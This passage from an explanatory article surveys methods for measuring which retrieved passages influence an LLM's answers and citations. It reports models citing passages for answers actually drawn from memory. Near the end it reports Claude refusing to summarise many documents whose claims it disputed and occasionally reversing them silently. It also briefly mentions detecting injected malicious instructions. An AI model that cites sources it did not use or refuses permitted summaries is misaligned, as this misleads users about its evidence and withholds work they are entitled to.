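Van Dort and Heuss next scaled the outputs of the components they had found, to check whether those components control citing. Increasing the outputs by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and hardly changed the answers. Reducing the outputs of a smaller set to 60% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. The tests used short questions with one document each, the same kind the team had used to find the components.

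Across the full set of short questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more citations to irrelevant documents. Strengthening them mostly makes the model more likely to cite, which doesn't by itself help it judge when a citation is deserved. Increasing their strength by only 10% gave the best compromise.

The harder test used 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. A citation was strictly correct only if the model cited every required document and no others. Strengthening the same components by 20% raised the share of strictly correct citations from 0.001 to 0.024, so over 97% of the answers still failed. Some of them had formatting problems, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. The components therefore also affect citing when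 there are several documents, but the improvement is far too small to be a practical repair.

On HotpotQA, strengthening the components also raised the share of correct answers, from 55% to 64%. That shouldn't happen if the components only produce citations. Some of them may also help the model read the documents, in which case citing and answering are less separate than van Dort and Heuss suggest.

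### What the three models can establish

Matching words can affect what a model cites. Command R+ and Qwen2.5-7B both cited passages after someone added a few matching words, and in Llama-3.1-8B a match between names had a large effect on whether the model cited at all.

This may happen more or less often in other models, and even models from the same family can differ internally. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect citations in long reports by two Llama models, counting a citation as correct if the document supported the claim. They measured the updates from attention, which reads the context, and from the feed-forward layers, which they treat as the source of recalled knowledge. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the two updates tended to point in similar directions when a citation was correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which van Dort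 and Heuss also studied, correct citations instead went with updates that carried separate information. A mechanism found in one model may therefore not exist in the same form in a larger one. All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The studies are also limited by their questions, most of which have short answers about public facts that a model may well already know. A model that can recall the capital of Uganda can answer correctly regardless of what its citation mechanism does. It would have much less to recall about a company's own handbook, but none of these studies tested private documents. RAGTruth, which has web passages and longer answers, had by far the lowest rates in Khan and Bhuyan's main test, so the results from Wikipedia may not carry over to other collections.

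Developers can run the planting test on their own documents, since it requires no access to the model's internals. They should repeat each unaltered prompt several times if the system's answers vary, and add irrelevant words to some passages as a second control.

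## Measuring which passages influenced an answer

The planting test tracks citations, so it doesn't measure which passage affected the claim itself. Other methods measure this without using the model's citations, either by removing passages and measuring what happens to the claim or by examining the calculations inside the model.

### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. Suppose a model with several passages in its prompt has answered "Berlin" to the question about the German capital. Software deletes one passage and computes how likely the model is to give the same answer without it. The model doesn't have to generate a new answer, because it can assign a probability to any text that follows a prompt.

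```
influence of passage i = log P(claim | question, all passages)
                       - log P(claim | question, all passages except i)
```

With natural logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.60 gives a score of 0.41, and no change gives 0. The score is negative if the claim becomes more likely without the passage, which can happen when the passage contradicts the claim.

Testing ten passages by deletion requires running the model eleven times, once with all the passages and once with each passage removed. The developer needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to a text they supply, but not to the model's weights.

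Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. Deleting whole passages is less likely to cause this than deleting single sentences.

### Two passages that agree

Leave-one-out has a more serious problem when passages repeat each other. Suppose block1 and block2 both name Berlin as the capital:

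| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only block1 | 0.88 |
| Only block2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.60 |

Deleting either block lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, so each gets a score of log(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02. Deleting both lowers it to 0.60, which gives a joint score of log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41. The two individual scores add up to 0.04, about a tenth of the joint score, so a developer who looked only at them would conclude that the passages hardly mattered. The remaining probability of 0.60 comes from the question and the model's memory.

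Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, handle this case better. They average a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents. Whichever block enters first adds 0.38 and the other adds 0.02, so each gets 0.20. The exact calculation needs one run for every subset of the passages, or 1,024 runs for ten passages. *TracLLM* (2025) describes an estimate that needs fewer runs because it uses a random sample of the orders.

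Search results often overlap, and *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) notes that real RAG systems don't always filter out duplicate sentences. Benchmarks can hide this problem by excluding questions whose answers appear more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a method that masks each element on a page in turn to find the evidence, then discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 78 of 115 questions whose answer appeared once, but only 11 of 30 whose answer was duplicated.

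### ContextCite and random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove many sources at once. Their method, ContextCite, usually treats each sentence of the context as a source and works in three steps:

1. It makes 32 or more altered prompts, keeping or deleting each source at random with equal probability.
2. It computes the probability of the original claim under each altered prompt.
3. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from the sources present.

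```
log(p / (1 - p)) ≈ b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wd·vd
```

Here *p* is the probability of the claim, and each *v* is 1 if that source is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights *w* are the influence scores. The left side is the log-odds of the claim. Unlike a probability, this has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula. The fitting method, LASSO, assumes that only a few sources matter for any one claim and sets most weights to zero, so a few runs are enough. In one example, 32 runs covered a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99.

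In the Berlin example, an ordinary linear fit to all four rows gives each block a weight of about 0.9, so neither block looks irrelevant. LASSO would shrink these weights somewhat. With neither block present, the linear fit predicts a probability of 0.68, but the true value is 0.60.

More copies make the problem worse. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random prompt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten, so 32 prompts have only about a 3% chance of revealing their joint effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear formula may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest testing it on a few altered prompts that weren't used for the fit, but with ten copies those prompts probably wouldn't reveal the joint effect either.

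ContextCite can also miss the source of a claim that follows from an earlier sentence of the answer. For example, a model might write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite deletes the passage with the birth year, it keeps the first sentence of the answer in place, so the model is still likely to give the same age.

A source can influence an answer without supporting its claims, so measuring influence can help find attacks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on contexts that contained malicious instructions, and it ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A check for support could miss an instruction that contained no evidence for the answer.

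### SelfCite's rewards

Removal can also help a model choose its citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a proposed citation by deleting the cited sentences and then by deleting everything else:

```
necessity   = log P(claim | all sentences)
            - log P(claim | all except the cited ones)

sufficiency = log P(claim | only the cited ones)
            - log P(claim | all sentences)

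reward      = necessity + sufficiency
```

A citation is necessary if the model is much less likely to generate the claim without the cited text. It is sufficient if the model remains likely to generate the claim with the cited text alone.

The Berlin example shows a weakness in the reward. A citation to block1 alone has a necessity of 0.02 and a sufficiency of -0.02, so its reward is zero, although block1 fully supports the claim. A citation to both blocks gets 0.41. If the prompt contained other passages with no effect on the claim, citing all of them too would leave the reward at 0.41.

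The reward therefore needs a safeguard against overlong citations. Chuang and colleagues limited most citations to 384 tokens when choosing among candidates. For training, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in rejected answers, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to cite more text. Without the added sentences, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

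The main experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters that could already cite sentences. Sampling ten candidate citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on such choices for about 2,000 questions gave 77.9 without sampling candidates, and combining the two methods gave 79.1. GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited text supported each statement, so the gains show better support but do not measure how much the cited sentences influenced the statements.

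After training, the model can cite without any removals, so the citations take little compute. But the reader again has only what the model wrote, with no measurement of which passages influenced that particular answer.

### Comparing complete distributions

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and leave-one-out uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the claim. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Attributing Response to Context*, compares the complete distributions:

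```
score of sentence i = sum over the answer's tokens of
    JSD(distribution with all sentences, distribution without sentence i)
```

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 bits if they are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model answers "A mosquito has two wings", and the method picks out the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings". Deleting that sentence affects the prediction of "two" more than that of any other word.

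Across four models, ARC-JSD found the right sentence more often than the other methods on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, with an average accuracy gain of about 10.7%. A sentence counted as right if the dataset marked it as evidence, so this also tests whether the sentence supports the answer.

Li and colleagues interpret uniformly small scores as a sign that the answer came from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. They suggest warning the user when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. In the Berlin example, if the only alternative to "Berlin" is one other word, deleting either block alone gives a score below 0.001 bits, which would trigger the warning. The warning would be wrong, because deleting both blocks gives about 0.09 bits. The passages influenced the answer, but each scored low because the other duplicated it.

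ARC-JSD needs a run for every sentence, which takes little compute for a paragraph but a lot for a long document. Li and colleagues calculate that ContextCite with 32 runs needs less compute than ARC-JSD only above 32 sentences. Their formula leaves document length out of ContextCite's compute, although longer documents make every run slower. ContextCite also keeps only about half the sentences in each run, so it should need less compute above around 16 sentences. MuSiQue contexts average 94 sentences, which is above both thresholds.

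### Reading the model's internals

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that measures influence without removing passages one by one. MIRAGE runs the model with all the passages and with none, and selects the answer tokens whose predictions change most. For each selected token, it finds the token that the model would have preferred without the passages. It then calculates how sensitive the choice between the two is to small changes in the internal representation of each context token. The answer cites the passages that contain the most influential context tokens.

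This calculation uses gradients, which developers can compute only if they have the model's weights. It takes two ordinary runs plus one backward pass (the step that calculates the gradients) for every selected token.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements of support in 83.4% of cases without tuning, and in 86.7% with a threshold set on labelled examples. An entailment model with machine translation reached 84.2%. On longer English answers, using MIRAGE instead of the model's own citations raised citation F1 from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B.

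An example from Qi and colleagues shows why judgments about support are a poor test of influence. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document in its prompt that described using the code to stop an alarm that had already gone off. An entailment model accepted the citation, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as correct because the document doesn't support the claim. But a model can misread a document and still base its answer on it, so MIRAGE's result is correct as a measure of influence only if the document played no part in the answer, which the example doesn't establish.

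MIRAGE can detect the combined effect of two duplicate passages because it first compares the answer with and without any context, but it may still divide the credit between them badly. It picks the highest-scoring context tokens however low their scores are, so it will return a source even if no single passage has much effect.

The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | Model runs for one answer | Access needed |
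|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per passage, plus one | Probabilities of the claim's tokens |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Probabilities of the claim's tokens |
| SelfCite, choosing citations | Two per candidate citation | Probabilities of the claim's tokens |
| SelfCite, after training | No extra runs | Weights, for the training |
| ARC-JSD | One per sentence, plus one | Probabilities of all possible tokens |
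| MIRAGE | Two, plus a backward pass per selected token | Weights |

ContextCite can use the same 32 runs to score every statement in an answer, and a developer can run them in parallel.

### Influence without probabilities

Some systems return only text. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, handle this case by deleting a document, generating a new answer and comparing it with the old one. Their system scores three things separately. Answer correctness is whether the answer matches the reference answer. Citation match is an F1 score that compares the titles of the cited documents with the titles the dataset lists as evidence. Influence measures how much the output changes:

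```
citation match  = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

answer change   = 1 - (words in both answers / words in either answer)
citation change = 1 - (sources cited by both / sources cited by either)
influence       = 0.8 × answer change + 0.2 × citation change
```

Faizan and Alharthi tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA. Each prompt contained ten documents, and the model could cite two. It answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, and its average citation match was 71.6%. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the influence test for this run because it would have needed about eleven answers per question, so their study does not estimate how often cited passages have no influence. They present the 18-point difference between citation match and correctness as a sign of the same mismatch across the whole dataset, but neither score measures influence.

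They report influence for one question, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two expected documents. The system labelled one of the two cited documents as having little influence and seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

However, these labels are relative. The cut-off is normally the median score for that question, so about half the documents will usually count as influential whatever their scores. Here the average influence was 0.97 out of 1, so even the "weak" cited document must have scored at least 0.65. Deleting almost any document changed most of the answer's words and its citations. A small model that rewrites its answer after any change to the prompt would produce the same pattern, so the test needs a control, such as replacing one irrelevant document with another.

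Word overlap is also a crude measure of change. In Worledge and colleagues' example about the moon's diameter, "3,475 kilometers" and "3,475,000 meters" mean the same thing but share no words, so the answer change would be 1.

Faizan and Alharthi prove that if the model gives each token in its answer a probability near 1, a changed answer implies a real shift in its output probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, since the probabilities can shift without changing the most likely token.

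### Finding unsupported sentences

If a sentence depends on the supplied evidence, it should become less likely when the evidence is missing. Bouke (2026) tests whether this can reveal unsupported sentences in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. The basic detector needs two runs for an answer, one with the context and one without it:

```
gap = average over the sentence's tokens of
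      log P(token | question, context) - log P(token | question, no context)
```

It flags sentences with a small gap. It then runs the model five more times, leaving out a different chunk of the context each time, to find the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. It shows the reader this chunk as possible evidence.

As with the Grounding Probe, the model that calculates these probabilities doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so the gap may not reflect what the writing model relied on.

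These are AUROC scores for ranking unsupported sentences above supported ones. Bouke used a model with 14 billion parameters for the gap:

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with other features and a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| AlignScore (trained verifier) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
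| MiniCheck (trained verifier) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Scoring each sentence separately worked better than giving every sentence its answer's average gap, which reduced the RAGTruth score to 0.690. But the best trained verifier and the judge still scored clearly higher on the first two datasets. Adding the context-sensitivity features to their scores didn't improve either on RAGTruth, though it helped weaker checkers.

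Bouke emphasises that the detector needs little computation. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, it uses about one forty-seventh as much as the judge. But that configuration has an AUROC of only 0.717, while MiniCheck reaches 0.831 with about 1.7 times the computation. The detector's main advantage is that it needs no labelled data for training, only for setting the threshold for flagging a sentence.

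This method can wrongly flag a supported sentence, because a model can answer many RAGBench questions from memory and the sentence may remain likely without its evidence. It can also miss an unsupported sentence when the topic of the context makes that sentence more likely. In the office example, the policy about buying monitors could have this effect on the unsupported sentence "The company also pays for your internet connection."

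Bouke also warns that a supported sentence may get flagged if several chunks repeat its evidence. This repetition affects the runs that remove one chunk at a time and could make the choice of chunk unreliable, but it shouldn't affect the basic gap, which is measured by removing all of them. Three people checked the chunks chosen for 120 supported sentences and found that 58% fully supported the sentence and about 24.5% partly supported it.

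### Contribution, necessity and origin

People can interpret the same influence score as measuring how much a passage raised a claim's probability, whether the model needed the passage to make the claim, or whether the claim came from the passage.

How much a passage raises the probability of an answer depends on what else is in the prompt. Block1 raises the probability of "Berlin" from 0.60 to 0.88 if it is the only passage, but from 0.88 to 0.90 if block2 is already there. Both results are correct, so a report of influence should specify which other passages were in the prompt.

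A passage is necessary if the model would not have made the claim without it. Generating a new answer with the passage removed tests this directly. Suppose the model always picks the most likely answer. With both blocks removed, "Berlin" still has a probability of 0.60 and is the most likely answer, so the blocks were not necessary, individually or together. If its probability without them were only 0.10 and "Bonn" were more likely, the model would need at least one of the blocks to answer "Berlin", but either would be enough.

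It is harder to tell whether the claim came from the passage. The 0.60 describes what the model could do without the passages, not how much of the actual answer came from memory. A high influence score doesn't prove that the claim came from the passage either, because deleting a document that says only that Bonn is no longer the capital could also make "Berlin" much less likely.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how memory affects the scores by training models on some documents and comparing the influence rankings before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across four methods, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues call the methods unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer can lose its high score once the model has learned the same fact. But if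 the model now relies less on the passage, its influence score should fall. The lower score is misleading when someone takes it to mean the passage is irrelevant.

The methods' scores also did not reliably separate knowledge in the prompt from knowledge in the model's weights. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims and reached a similar conclusion about removing single passages.

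Deleting a passage gives the clearest evidence of where an answer came from when the fact can't have been in the model's training data. If only one passage gives the birth date of an invented novelist, and the model becomes very unlikely to produce the correct date without it, the date almost certainly came from that passage. For a well-known fact such as Germany's capital, replacing "Berlin" with another city in every passage is more informative than deleting the passages, because the new answer can show whether the model used the text.

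## How often answers from memory carry citations, and whether this can be detected

Abbas and colleagues used replacement to estimate how often models answer from memory and still cite a passage. They ran the test on six open models, then used the results to compare ten ways of detecting such answers.

### Changing a date in every passage

Suppose a model gets the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" along with passages that give the right year, and it answers "1889" with a citation. Software then replaces that year with an invented one throughout the passages, including their titles:

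```
Original   title: 1889 World's Fair
           text:  The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.

Edited     title: 1861 World's Fair
           text:  The Eiffel Tower opened in 1861.
```

The model then answers the same question from the edited passages. Abbas and colleagues treat the date as coming from the passages if the model gives 1861, and from memory if it still gives 1889. They class answers that give neither year as undetermined and leave them out of the results. They also skip any question that contains the value itself, because the model could read it there.

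Abbas and colleagues call this counterfactual value substitution. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, because software only has to look for two strings in the new answer.

### How often the original value came back

The main test used 800 factual questions from ASQA, with five retrieved passages each. These are the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Answers from memory | Rate | Answers from memory with a citation |
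|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, as did 93% to 98% of the answers from the passages. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about where a value came from by checking whether it had a citation. The two smallest models often left citations out whatever the source, probably because they follow formatting instructions poorly.

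The part of an answer that comes from memory can be small. Qwen2.5 7B was asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the model answered that Jerry Reed played him in the 1977 film, and cited three passages. The test counts this as an answer from memory because of the date, but the actor's name, which is what the user wanted, may well have come from the passages.

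Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rises with size, although the 3B and 7B models have nearly the same rate. The clearest evidence for the trend is the gap between the two smallest models and the largest. A likely reason is that larger models know more facts to fall back on. But the model family matters at least as much, since Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

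Example answers in the prompt can also raise the rate. When Abbas and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no detectable difference.

The rate also depends on how far the edit moves a date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
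| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that refuses to move an event by 150 years is showing good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept this and write that their test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". They consider the smallest edits the closest approximation to a test of where answers come from, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates for these two models than the figures in the main table. (Qwen2.5 7B didn't always show such judgement. After one edit it wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967.)

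In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had already altered drug doses, dates, names and other facts in documents and found that models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Llama 3 kept its answer in 21% of cases and Claude Opus in 59%. These rates are higher partly because they cover only questions the model could answer correctly by itself. Wu and colleagues didn't measure citations.

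### The year that stayed in the titles

The first version of the test by Abbas and colleagues had a serious flaw, because it edited the text of each passage but not the title. One passage about the 2016 Olympics gave the year as 2029, but its title was still "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

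People who checked the labels without seeing them disagreed with 18 of 97, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. In the original results, between 31% and 95% of the answers attributed to memory had the true value still visible in a title or in the question. The researchers corrected both problems and ran the test again:

| Model | Questions | Corrected rate | Original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
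| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ELI5 (long explanations) | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QAMPARI (lists of answers) | 2.4% | 16.2% |

Abbas and colleagues say the error roughly doubled the rates. That fits the two Qwen models on ASQA, but the error raised Llama's rate by less than half and made the QAMPARI rate almost seven times too high. The corrected figures for ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on only four and three answers from memory, respectively.

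Some clues may still remain because the software replaces only exact strings. For example, a passage that mentions the tower's centenary in 1989 would still reveal the year it opened. Qwen2.5 7B supposedly took 35 values from memory, but it didn't produce six of them when asked without any passages. Other details in the passages may have let it work out those six values or helped it recall them.

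### Answers that give both values

Qwen2.5 14B often gave both the edited value and the true one, and added a note that the source looked wrong. The test hadn't allowed for such answers. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model gave the edited year, 2029, and added that "this could be an error in the provided information."

It did this in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total. Llama did it five times, Qwen2.5 7B once and the smaller models never. The 14B model also objected in 43 cases when the edit moved the date by only two to five years, so it wasn't just rejecting impossible dates.

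This is a very good way to respond to a doubtful source, but it makes the model's rate hard to interpret. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, which gives the 13.3% in the main table. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20.0%, and counting them as answers from memory would raise it to 46.7%. None of these choices is clearly right, because the answers draw on both the passages and the model's memory.

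Human judges had the same difficulty. After the correction, three graduate students each judged 120 answers from the 14B model without seeing the automatic labels. Individually they agreed with the labels 77% to 82% of the time, and their majority verdict did so 82.8% of the time. They agreed with one another only 75% to 81% of the time. The majority differed from the labels on 20 answers. In 18 of these, the label attributed the answer to the passages and the students attributed it to memory, and 15 of the 18 were answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. Most of the disagreement was therefore over how to classify objections, not over plain answers.

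### Ten detectors compared

An application can't keep feeding its model false passages to find out where each claim came from. It needs a detector that works on an ordinary answer. Abbas and colleagues scored ten methods on the same claims, using the results of the substitution test as the correct labels. These are the average AUROCs across the six models:

| What the method measures | Methods | Average AUROC |
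|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change over a whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing passages or keeping only some of them | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Margin between the likelihoods of competing answers | 1 | 0.46 |

The best methods test only the token that carries the value. In "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", they compare the model's predictions for the year with and without the passages. If the passages hardly change those predictions, the year was probably already in the model's memory. A score for the whole sentence averages over about a dozen tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the year.

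Removing passages one at a time works less well, partly because the remaining passages often contain the same value. ContextCite, which removes many sources at random, scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B, about the same as guessing.

The average of 0.79 is optimistic for two reasons. Abbas and colleagues told their detector which value to examine, information a real application wouldn't have. When the detector had to score every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious, its AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The average also weights all six models equally, although the smallest supplied only six answers from memory. On the other five, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.70 for Llama to 0.83 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. It did worst on the two models that answered from memory most often, where a detector would be most useful.

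### Knowing a fact and using it

Even the best signal doesn't directly measure where an answer came from. It measures how much the passages added to what the model already knew. Abbas and colleagues showed the difference by asking Qwen2.5 7B for each value without any passages:

| Could the model give the value without passages? | Claims | Kept its own value after the edit | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
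| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |

Knowing a fact made the model over four times as likely to give it instead of following the edited passage, but the model still followed the passage for 191 of the 220 facts it knew. A detector that looks for prior knowledge will tend to flag those 191 claims along with the 29 it should catch.

The 191 claims also show why we can't use the rates in the main table to measure how often a model uses its memory in ordinary work. When the passages gave the true date, the model may have relied on them, on its memory or on both. The test shows only that the model would have followed the passages if they had contradicted its memory.

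Signals from inside the model might do better, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test any based on hidden states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These separated memory from context with an F1 of up to 0.96, averaged over the two classes. However, their memory examples were facts the model knew that weren't in the passage, and their context examples were facts in the passage that the model didn't know. The training data left out the hard case, in which the model knows a fact that is also in the passage. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising whether the model knows a fact.

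*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's internal states on texts from its training data and on new texts, but acknowledges that this measure can't show whether any individual answer used the context or memory. Asking the model directly may not help either. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines the possibility that a model asked about its source only checks whether the answer fits its existing knowledge, which would again confuse having knowledge with using it.

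### Why the entailment checks failed

Abbas and colleagues call the failure of entailment checks structural, because a model that answers from memory then cites a passage that agrees with its answer. They are right about ordinary passages. If a model answers 1889 from memory and block1 also gives 1889, even a perfect checker would accept the citation.

But this argument can't explain the result of their own test, because the edit had removed the true value from every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the year would have separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model reached only 0.53 when it read the cited passages, and on average it gave higher support scores to the answers from memory. It evidently didn't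 detect that the number didn't match. None of the four entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tried was good enough to be useful, but all four were small classifiers of a similar type.

Stronger checkers can detect changed numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) replaced numbers in true claims with random ones and had models compare the claims with the evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 90% of the altered claims. A version of Qwen3 8B they had trained only on unaltered claims rejected 12.5%, because it had learned to confirm claims that looked familiar.

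A second experiment by Aarnes and Setty is closer to the substitution test, because the number changes in the evidence while the claim stays the same. They used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor revised a figure. Without extra training, Qwen3 8B judged 91% of cases correctly. Training on such revisions raised this to 98%, while training on the claims from the first experiment, half of them altered, lowered it to 78%. The evidence was a single sentence, which is easier to check than a 100-word passage, but the results make it very likely that a better verifier would have caught most of the contradictions that the entailment models missed.

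So entailment checks can catch an answer from memory when the passages contradict it, provided the checker handles numbers well. No check for support can detect that an answer came from memory if the passages agree with what the model remembers.

### When a flag is worth its cost

A detector could still be useful if it flagged doubtful claims for the reader. Whether this pays depends on how many flags are right and on how much worse a missed claim is than a false alarm. Abbas and colleagues call the ratio of these two costs *c*. If a false alarm costs 1, a correct flag saves *c*:

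```
net gain per flag = precision × c - (1 - precision)

worthwhile when     precision > 1 / (1 + c)
```

If missing an answer from memory is as bad as a false alarm, *c* is 1 and more than half the flags must be right. If it is five times as bad, *c* is 5 and the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%.

The highest precision on any model was 45%, for Qwen2.5 14B. At that precision, 45 of every 100 flags are right and 55 are wrong. If a missed answer from memory and a false flag do equal harm, the reader would be better off without the flags. If a missed answer does five times as much harm (*c* = 5), the flags prevent 225 units of harm and cause 55, counting each false flag as one unit. With equal harms, flagging had no net benefit for any of the six models because answers from memory were too rare for a detector of this quality.

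When the two kinds of error were weighted unequally, flagging helped some models much more than others. With *c* at 3, it cut the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5 14B, 7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3% for Llama, and not at all for the other three. The largest reduction was 46%, for the 14B model with *c* at 5, but it required flagging 35% of all claims. If one claim in five came from memory, the rate Abbas and colleagues mention for this model, a reduction of that size would mean catching about two thirds of those claims, and roughly six in ten flags would be false. The one-in-five rate also matches the figure that excludes the 140 objections, so a system that had to handle those answers too might do worse.

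Whether *c* should be as high as 5 depends on how much harm hidden reliance on memory does. It usually does little if the answer is true and the cited passage supports it. The serious mistakes are those in which the model repeats an old fact that the document has since corrected. The claim and the passage then disagree, so a good verifier should catch the error more reliably than a detector of prior knowledge would.

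### What is missing, and what larger models do

The substitution test covers only claims with a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a claim, but only 16.5% of the ELI5 answers and 21.8% of the QAMPARI answers did. Between 19% and 24% of the cases were undetermined, and they may differ from the rest. The software also handled some numbers badly. For example, it treated dates before 1600 as ordinary quantities and once changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. Leaving out the cases with such faults changes the rate for Qwen2.5 7B only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

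The 8.2% counts answers that stay the same after an edit, so it isn't comparable with the 14.0% that Khan and Bhuyan measured for the same model on Natural Questions using a planting test, which counts citations that move.

A bigger limitation is that the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models may be more affected, and one study of summaries is consistent with this. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave models pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim was one the model would accept. Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents faithfully 7 percentage points less often when it wouldn't accept the claim. The difference was 26 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the study counts refusals as unfaithful. On safety topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of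 the documents whose claims it wouldn't accept and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%, so a large difference doesn't mean that the model was substituting its own facts.

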